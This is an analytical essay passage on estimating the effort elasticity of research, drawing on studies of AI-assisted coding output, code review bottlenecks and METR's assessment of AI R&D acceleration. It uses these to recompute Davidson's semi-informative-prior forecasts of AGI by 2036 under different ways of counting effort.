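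MATH-500 is easy to score because every problem has a known answer, but the highest score among many attempts is partly luck. If every prompting method had a true accuracy of 75% and the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 40 would score about 77.2% and the best of 120 about 77.6%. Three laboratories would then appear to beat one even though none had found a better method. Testing the winning method on new problems guards against this error. Schmidgall and Moor tested the single laboratory's best method on three other benchmarks, where it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points, so at least part of that laboratory's progress was real.

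Many research goals have no such test. If people must judge each result, the judges get more work as attempts become easier to produce, and the number of judges then limits the pace of research. Software companies have already run into this problem.

### More code and the limits of review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them. The company did not limit its engineers' use of commercial AI tools.

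Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise came from changes across the whole company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant.

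The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers wrote comments on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. If the company had kept the share receiving comments at the original 39%, and reviewers had commented on no more pull requests than they did, total pull requests could have risen only 1.7-fold. By this rough estimate, output per developer would have risen by about 13% instead of more than doubling. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so some of the lost review may have been unnecessary, though He and colleagues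 had no direct data on defects or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

Other organisations may handle the extra code differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and finds that people reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both groups.

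A review bottleneck can make the elasticity look low even when expanding both writing and review would raise output much more. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 120. If AI doubles the writing, the team completes 120 changes, an increase of only 20%. Adding enough reviewers, or finding a safe way to automate their work, would let it complete 200. If each change depended on the last, however, extra reviewers would make little difference. A forecaster who expects every kind of effort to increase should not use an elasticity from a team that expanded only its writing.

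Higher output per developer also doesn't mean that work gets finished sooner. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. A developer who merges twice as many changes, each taking 22% longer, has about 2.4 times as many under way at once. The company may therefore finish more projects each year without finishing any one sooner.

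### From saved code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare developers who used AI with similar developers who did not. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

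According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The paper also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. Measured by usage, the elasticity would look close to zero, but usage is a poor measure of technical progress because it depends on users' free time as well as on how many apps exist.

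Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, σ, is only 0.25. If the two initially contribute equally and human effort stays fixed, doubling AI effort would then raise output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both would double output, under the usual assumption of constant returns. Output can therefore respond weakly to AI labour alone even if ε for research effort as a whole is much higher.

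Dividing the logarithm of the rise in releases by that of the rise in commits gives 0.25. This is not an effort elasticity, because commits result from effort but don't measure it directly. AI tools may divide the same work into more commits, or developers may save experiments that they would once have discarded. In either case, effort rose by less than 180%, and the elasticity of releases with respect to effort is higher than 0.25.

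### When effort is hard to count and gains come late

Effort is also hard to measure inside a single company. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Counting only the tool as effort gives an elasticity of output of 0.18. If effort also includes the developer, at an assumed cost of $15,000 a month, total spending rose by only 5% and the elasticity is about 10.

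Neither number is a sound basis for a forecast. The lower one comes from counting a twentyfold rise in a small expense as a twentyfold rise in labour. The higher one comes from crediting cheap software with work that would have been expensive for people to do, so it mostly measures a fall in the price of labour. A useful number would be the hours of human work the agents replaced, but calculating it requires knowing how long people would have taken without them.

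The estimated effect also depends on how long after adoption output is measured. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, but AI multiplied monthly output by 1.51 three months after adoption and by 1.99 after nine months. The later gains may reflect practice, but AI models also improved over the same period, and He and colleagues could not separate the two. Some of the difference between projects and releases on GitHub may likewise come from projects that developers had started but not yet finished.

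The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Newer repositories may have had fewer connections that a change could break, or a more modern design. An average across the company would not describe either group well.

### The pace of progress inside an AI company

Evidence from an AI company is more directly relevant to AGI, because the company is trying to build better AI. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In August, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

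METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's main findings. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index that combines many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

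METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models depends on the data used. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

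To turn this into an elasticity, a forecaster needs to know how much AI increased the company's research labour. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

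The next table treats the productivity gain as an increase in effective research labour. It attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would make it 1.72 times as fast.

| Increase in effective labour | ε if progress is 1.3 times as fast | ε if 1.9 times | ε if 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.31 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| 3 times | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
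| 6 times | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 12 times | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The possible values of ε run from 0.09 to 1.38, so the assessment is much better evidence that progress accelerated than it is about ε. If the staff ratings are right, ε is probably low, but the same acceleration implies a much higher value if staff greatly overrate the help they get. These values also describe added labour alone, not labour and computing power together.

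METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. This differs from the GitHub findings, perhaps because benchmarks can score a new model automatically, whereas people have to decide whether an app is ready to release. Cheap attempts should help most with progress on well-specified tasks.

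The rating of 12 is also recent. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with a previous model, while the benchmark trend covers a full year. If effective labour averaged only four times its level without AI over that year, ε would be 0.39 instead of 0.22. Models that finished training in the autumn also include work done in earlier months, when the agents were weaker, so the benchmark scores may not yet reflect the latest productivity gains.

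## Which elasticities justify counting effort instead of years

Published estimates of the effort elasticity, ε, run from almost zero to above 1. How much the exact value matters to a forecast depends on how the forecaster counts effort. ε can change the forecast severalfold if she gives every unit of research the same chance of success, but it may drop out of the calculation if she gives every 1% increase in total research the same chance. Davidson counted percentage increases to get his 8% chance of AGI by 2036, double the figure he got by counting calendar years.

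### How failures lower the estimate

Davidson's 2021 framework treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown probability of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with an estimate of that probability and lowers it after each failed trial.

The best-known rule for estimating the chance of success after repeated failures is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

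That figure depends on an implausible starting point. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so with yearly trials, it would have implied in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Switching to monthly trials would have raised the ten-year chance to 99%, though nothing about the research had changed.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

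- The **first-trial probability**, 1/F, is the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- The number of **virtual successes**, v, sets how firmly she holds that initial estimate. It is as if she had already seen v successes in v × F imaginary trials.
- The **start date** determines which failures count.
- The **trial definition** is the amount of time or effort that makes up one trial.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

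p = 1/(F + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2 and v is 1. Davidson mostly used one virtual success, which gives a simple formula for the chance of success within the next m trials:

P = m/(F − 1 + n + m)

He estimated the first-trial probability from how often comparable efforts succeed. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to develop and found that they took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he made his estimate for AGI more cautious. Unsolved mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 a year, with a central value of 1/300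 that gives a 25% chance of success within a century.

With F = 300, 64 past failures and 16 years to go, P is 16/379, or 4.2%. P would be 1.5% with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 8.9% with 1/100. The choice of comparable efforts can therefore matter more than the choice between years and researcher-years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes these comparisons, along with the upward adjustments from the other trial definitions, as the most important part of the framework.

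### Three ways to count researcher-years

Davidson compared three definitions of a trial based on researchers' work.

| One trial | Trials per year in a steadily growing field | His view |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Grow exponentially | Unreasonable |
| A 1% increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year | Rise by the same amount each year | Plausible results, weak theoretical basis |
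| A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | Stay constant | Preferred |

Counting each researcher-year as a trial makes the forecaster too confident. If the workforce grows by 11% a year, each year adds roughly a tenth to all the work done so far. After a long run of failures, the chance of success in the next year settles at about 10%. Davidson objected that a forecaster would be just as optimistic after a thousand years of growing but unsuccessful effort. Counting researcher-years also concentrates most of the probability in a few decades, which he thought unjustified when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

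Counting percentage increases within each calendar year avoids that overconfidence. A year with 100 researchers counts as about 460 trials, and a year with 1,000 counts as about 690. But Davidson couldn't find a simple way to derive this definition from the usual economic model of research.

His preferred definition does follow from that model, the research production function. With the parallel-effort exponent λ set to 1 and φ below 1, it gives

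A ∝ R^(1/(1−φ))

where A is the level of technology and R is total researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a constant percentage. Davidson assumed that each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI, so each 1% increase in researcher-years does too. This suits a forecaster who can't say whether AGI needs twice as much research as the field has done or a thousand times as much.

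He acknowledged a weakness in all three definitions. Impressive results attract people, so recent growth in the number of researchers is evidence that the field is making progress. The model counts the extra researchers only as additional work.

### From 4% to 8%

To convert a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year into a probability per 1% increase in researcher-years, Davidson assumed that the yearly figure describes a typical field, whose workforce grows by 4.3% a year. That was the average growth rate of the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

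In a steadily growing field, the number of 1% increases each year is proportional to the growth rate. AI therefore goes through 11/4.3, or about 2.6, times as many trials a year as the typical field. Its 64 years of failure count as 164, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 41:

P = 41/(299 + 164 + 41) = 8%

Having 2.6 times as many trials only doubles the probability, because the past failures also count for more.

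The result is sensitive to the growth rates of both AI and the typical field. None of the sources Davidson reviewed directly measured the number of AI researchers over time, and the growth rates they suggested ranged from 3% to 21%. At 3%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%, lower than with calendar years, because AI would be growing more slowly than a typical field. At 21%, the chance is 11%. If the typical field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, his central figure falls from 8% to about 5%.

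His overall central estimate for 2036 was also about 8%, but it combines several methods, including one that defines trials by computing power and gave 15% on its own. It also gives some weight to AGI being impossible. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the overall estimate falls to 4.6%.

### Why λ can cancel

Davidson maintained that a λ below 1 would leave his researcher-year results unchanged.

With λ included, technology depends on the running total of L^λ, where L is the number of researchers, instead of total researcher-years. If the workforce has grown at rate g for a long time, that total grows at rate λg. Each field's trials per year are therefore proportional to λg, and the comparison between AI and the typical field becomes

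(λ × 11%)/(λ × 4.3%) = 2.6

λ cancels. At λ = 0.5, AI goes through half as many trials a year as it would at λ = 1, but so does the typical field. To keep the typical field's chance of success the same, the forecaster has to make each trial about twice as likely to succeed, which restores the original result for AI.

This argument holds only if λ is above zero. At λ = 0, extra researchers contribute nothing, both fields advance at the same pace, and the forecast goes back to 4%. But it would be strange for the forecast to jump from 4% to 8% as soon as λ rose to 0.001.

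The jump comes from assuming that exponential growth began in the indefinite past, as Davidson's derivation does. If research instead started from nothing t years ago, its effective total is proportional to

(e^(λgt) − 1)/(λg)

which grows at rate

λg/(1 − e^(−λgt))

This is close to λg only when λgt is well above 1. The next table gives the growth rates after 64 years, with both fields starting from nothing.

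| λ | Growth of effective total, AI | Growth of effective total, typical field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 4.6% | 2.4 |
| 0.36 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.0 |

At λ = 0.36, λgt is 2.5 for AI but 1.0 for the typical field, so λ does not cancel. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be a little over 6% if the ratio had been 1.7 throughout, and about 5.5% if it had been 1.4. The true chance is probably between these results and 8%, because AI researchers in 1956 could already draw on earlier work in mathematics and computing.

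Growth must also stay steady. Suppose AGI has not arrived by 2026 and growth then changes for ten years. The table applies Davidson's percentage counting to that decade, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year and exponential growth from long before 1956 until 2026.

| Growth of AI effort, 2026–2036 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.36 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% a year, as before | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
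| 21% a year | 5.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Doubling every year | 8.7% | 12% | 20% |

λ makes no difference while the old trend continues, but it matters a good deal if effort surges. The forecasters with most reason to count researchers, those who expect a sudden expansion, therefore can't rely on the cancellation.

### Counting effective effort in absolute units

A forecaster might reject percentage increases and give equal chances to equal amounts of effective effort. If the workforce has grown at rate g for t years, its effective effort is

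N(t) = (e^(εgt) − 1)/(εg)

The unit is one year of work at the field's original size, and at ε = 0, N(t) is simply t.

Laplace's rule is easy to apply to N if each trial is very small. The chance of continued failure between two dates is then the ratio of effective effort at those dates, so

P = 1 − N(t₁)/N(t₂)

Suppose research began in 1956, research effort has grown continuously at 11% a year, and there is no AGI by 2026. At ε = 0.36, effective effort totals 379 units after 70 years and 575 after 80, so the chance of success by 2036 is 1 − 379/575, or 34%.

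The first column of results below repeats this calculation for other values of ε. The remaining columns use a lower first-trial probability, set for each ε so that a typical field growing at 4.3% a year has a 25% chance of success in its first century, to match Davidson's central assumption. All these figures are a sensitivity exercise, not a forecast.

| ε | Laplace's rule, 11% growth | Lower first-trial probability, 11% growth | Lower, with 21% growth from 2026 | Lower, with effort doubling yearly from 2026 |
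|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 14% |
| 0.36 | 34% | 15% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 25% | 30% | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 62% | 75% | 99% |

The 21% rate is the yearly growth in attendance at the largest AI conferences between 2011 and 2018. Yearly doubling matches staff growth at some leading AI companies, which are only part of the field. The last column is an extreme case, because ten years of doubling would multiply the field's effort by about a thousand, which human recruitment alone could hardly achieve.

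The choice between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5 changes the result under absolute counting by a factor of about two with Laplace's rule and more than three with the lower first-trial probability. It has little or no effect under percentage counting with steady growth.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success each time effective effort doubles, however often it has doubled without success. In Davidson's central case, the chance per doubling of researcher-years starts at only about 6% and falls after each failure. This difference explains most of the gap between the 67% in the table and the 5% his method gives for the same decade.

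Lowering the first-trial probability hardly changes the result at ε = 1, because so much of the work is recent. By 2026 the field has done about 20,000 times the work of its first year, and the next decade triples that total. With this much effort, the result depends little on an initial belief that a typical field would take centuries to succeed.

But a method that gives recent work such a high chance of producing AGI also implies that AGI should probably have arrived by now. With the lower first-trial probability, ε = 1 implies an 80% chance of success by 2026, compared with 19% at ε = 0. Davidson recommended that forecasters who are unsure which method is right give each some weight, then reduce the weight of those that make the failure so far surprising. If a forecaster starts with equal weights on the five values of ε in the table, the weight on ε = 1 falls from 20% to about 7%. At 11%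 growth, her average probability for 2036 is then 15%, compared with 22% with equal weights.

### When effective effort grows twice as fast as years

The choice of ε matters most when effective effort grows much faster than the count of elapsed years. After t years, the count of years grows at a rate of 1/t, since the eleventh year adds 10% to the first ten and the seventy-first adds only 1.4% to the first seventy. Effective effort grows at εg/(1 − e^(−εgt)). Dividing the second rate by the first gives

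growth of effective effort/growth of years = x/(1 − e^(−x)), where x = εgt

This ratio reaches 2 when x is about 1.6. For AI after 70 years at 11% growth, gt is 7.7, so the required elasticity is 1.6/7.7, or about 0.21. At ε = 0.1, effective effort still grows 1.4 times as fast as years, and at ε = 0.36 it grows three times as fast.

A forecaster can apply the test without knowing g or t separately, because gt is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the workforce has grown.

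| Growth of the workforce since the start | ε at which effective effort grows twice as fast as years |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 0.69 |
| 100 times | 0.35 |
| 2,200 times (AI, at 11% for 70 years) | 0.21 |

In a field that has grown only fivefold, even researcher-years grow just twice as fast as calendar years. In AI, the managers' estimates of 0.33 to 0.5 would be more than high enough to pass the test if they applied to discovery as well as engineering. An elasticity of 0.2, as in Putnam's software equation, would fall just short. But the factor-of-two threshold is arbitrary, and a forecaster who needs more precision can calculate N directly.

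The test also assumes that the workforce grew steadily. If most of the growth came in the past few years, the early decades contributed relatively little work, and effective effort would overtake calendar years at a lower elasticity.

### If the elasticity falls as the field grows

Extra researchers may help less in a large field than in a small one. Under percentage counting, this can prevent λ from cancelling. Suppose λ is 0.6 in the typical field but 0.4 in AI, because AI has expanded so quickly. AI then goes through 1.7 times as many trials a year as the typical field, instead of 2.6 times, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to about 6%. If λ in AI were about 40% of its value in the typical field, AI's faster growth would bring no advantage. Davidson left λ out of his equation, so he did not consider that it might differ between fields.

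φ must also be the same in both fields. If new ideas get harder to find more quickly in AI, the same growth in researchers produces less growth in technology, and AI goes through fewer trials. If they get harder to find more slowly, it goes through more.

Under absolute counting, a future fall in the elasticity lowers the forecast only modestly. Suppose ε was 0.5 from 1956 to 2026, and adding researchers after that does not speed up progress. Laplace's rule then gives a 36% chance of success by 2036, compared with 43% if ε stays at 0.5 and 12.5% if it was always zero. The larger workforce of 2026 makes progress 47 times as fast as that of 1956, so ten more years at that pace would add more than half as much progress as the previous 70 years.

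The forecaster therefore needs to know how much faster the field works now than when it was small, as well as what more staff would achieve today. That speedup depends on the average elasticity over the field's whole history. If effort is about to surge, the elasticity from now on becomes important again.

### If AGI needs several steps

Modeling research as a series of coin tosses makes success at least as likely in the first year as in any later year. But AGI may require several breakthroughs, some of which build on others. Davidson extended his model in two ways to address this.

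In his conjunctive model, researchers must complete several independent tasks, in any order. Each task has its own first-trial probability, and the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances of completing each one. To isolate the effect of having several tasks, he kept the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25%. With two tasks, this gives each a first-trial probability of about 1/100.

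The chance of completing both by 2020 is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and by 2036 it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given that at least one was unfinished in 2020, the chance of finishing by 2036 is

(20.0% − 15.4%)/(100% − 15.4%) = 5.4%

This is higher than the 4.2% for a single task, and with 100 tasks it is 6.9%. Extra tasks make success very unlikely in the early years and, because the chance over the whole century is fixed, more likely in later years.

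His sequential model requires the steps to happen one after another, with at most one per trial. Simulations of this model showed the same pattern more strongly. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success starts lower than in the simple model and overtakes it after about 50 years of effort. Beyond that point, the two models agree to within a factor of about two.

Both results depend on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain, so the field might be one step from success. Davidson also calculated what happens if the forecaster knows that several independent tasks remain unfinished after 64 years. Starting from Laplace's rule for each task, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one task left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures assume that success on the other tasks is no evidence of how difficult the remaining ones are, which he considered an aggressive assumption.

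His extensions answer the objection that coin tosses give the wrong probabilities in early years, but they don't address whether more researchers can shorten each step. If every step needs a five-year experiment, counting researcher-years will exaggerate progress even in a sequential model.

A fixed delay also matters mainly when the forecaster knows how far the field has progressed. Suppose AGI needs three years of final testing that no amount of effort can shorten. At ε = 0.36, Laplace's rule gives a 34% chance of success by 2036 with or without the delay, because if AGI doesn't exist in 2026, she knows only that the rest of the work was unfinished in 2023. If she also knows that testing has not begun by 2026, success by 2036 requires the rest of the work to be finished between 2026 and 2033, and the chance falls to 25%.

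### If AI agents do part of the research

Davidson's growth data end in 2019, before AI agents could do much research. He counts only people's work in his researcher-years, so including agents requires deciding how much human work each agent replaces.

Suppose the human workforce keeps growing at 11% a year and agents gradually multiply its effective size by ten between 2026 and 2036. The table compares forecasts with and without the agents, all using the lower first-trial probability.

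| Method | Agents left out | Agents included |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage increases, λ = 0.36 | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| Percentage increases, λ = 1 | 5.1% | 10% |
| Absolute units, ε = 0.36 | 15% | 22% |
| Absolute units, ε = 1 | 62% | 88% |

Leaving the agents out lowers the forecast noticeably in every row, and halves it with percentage increases at λ = 1. The tenfold figure is an assumption that a forecaster would have to keep revising, since agents improve every few months.

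Agents also use computing power that other experiments need. Davidson treated computing separately and defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. He suggested that future work could combine labour and computing in one measure, L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is computing power and α is the weight on labour.

Take a weight of 0.8 on labour, as Douglas and Verstyuk assumed, with labour growing at 11% a year and computing power doubling every two years, or about 35% a year. Combined effort then grows at

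0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 35% = 16% a year

and the chance of AGI by 2036 in his researcher-year model rises from 8% to about 10%. That is probably too large an increase, because the calculation leaves the typical field's growth at 4.3% even though its researchers use computers too. At a weight of one third, based on researchers' share of the cost of developing AI models, combined effort would grow at 27% a year, so the forecast would depend more on the supply of computing power than on the number of researchers.
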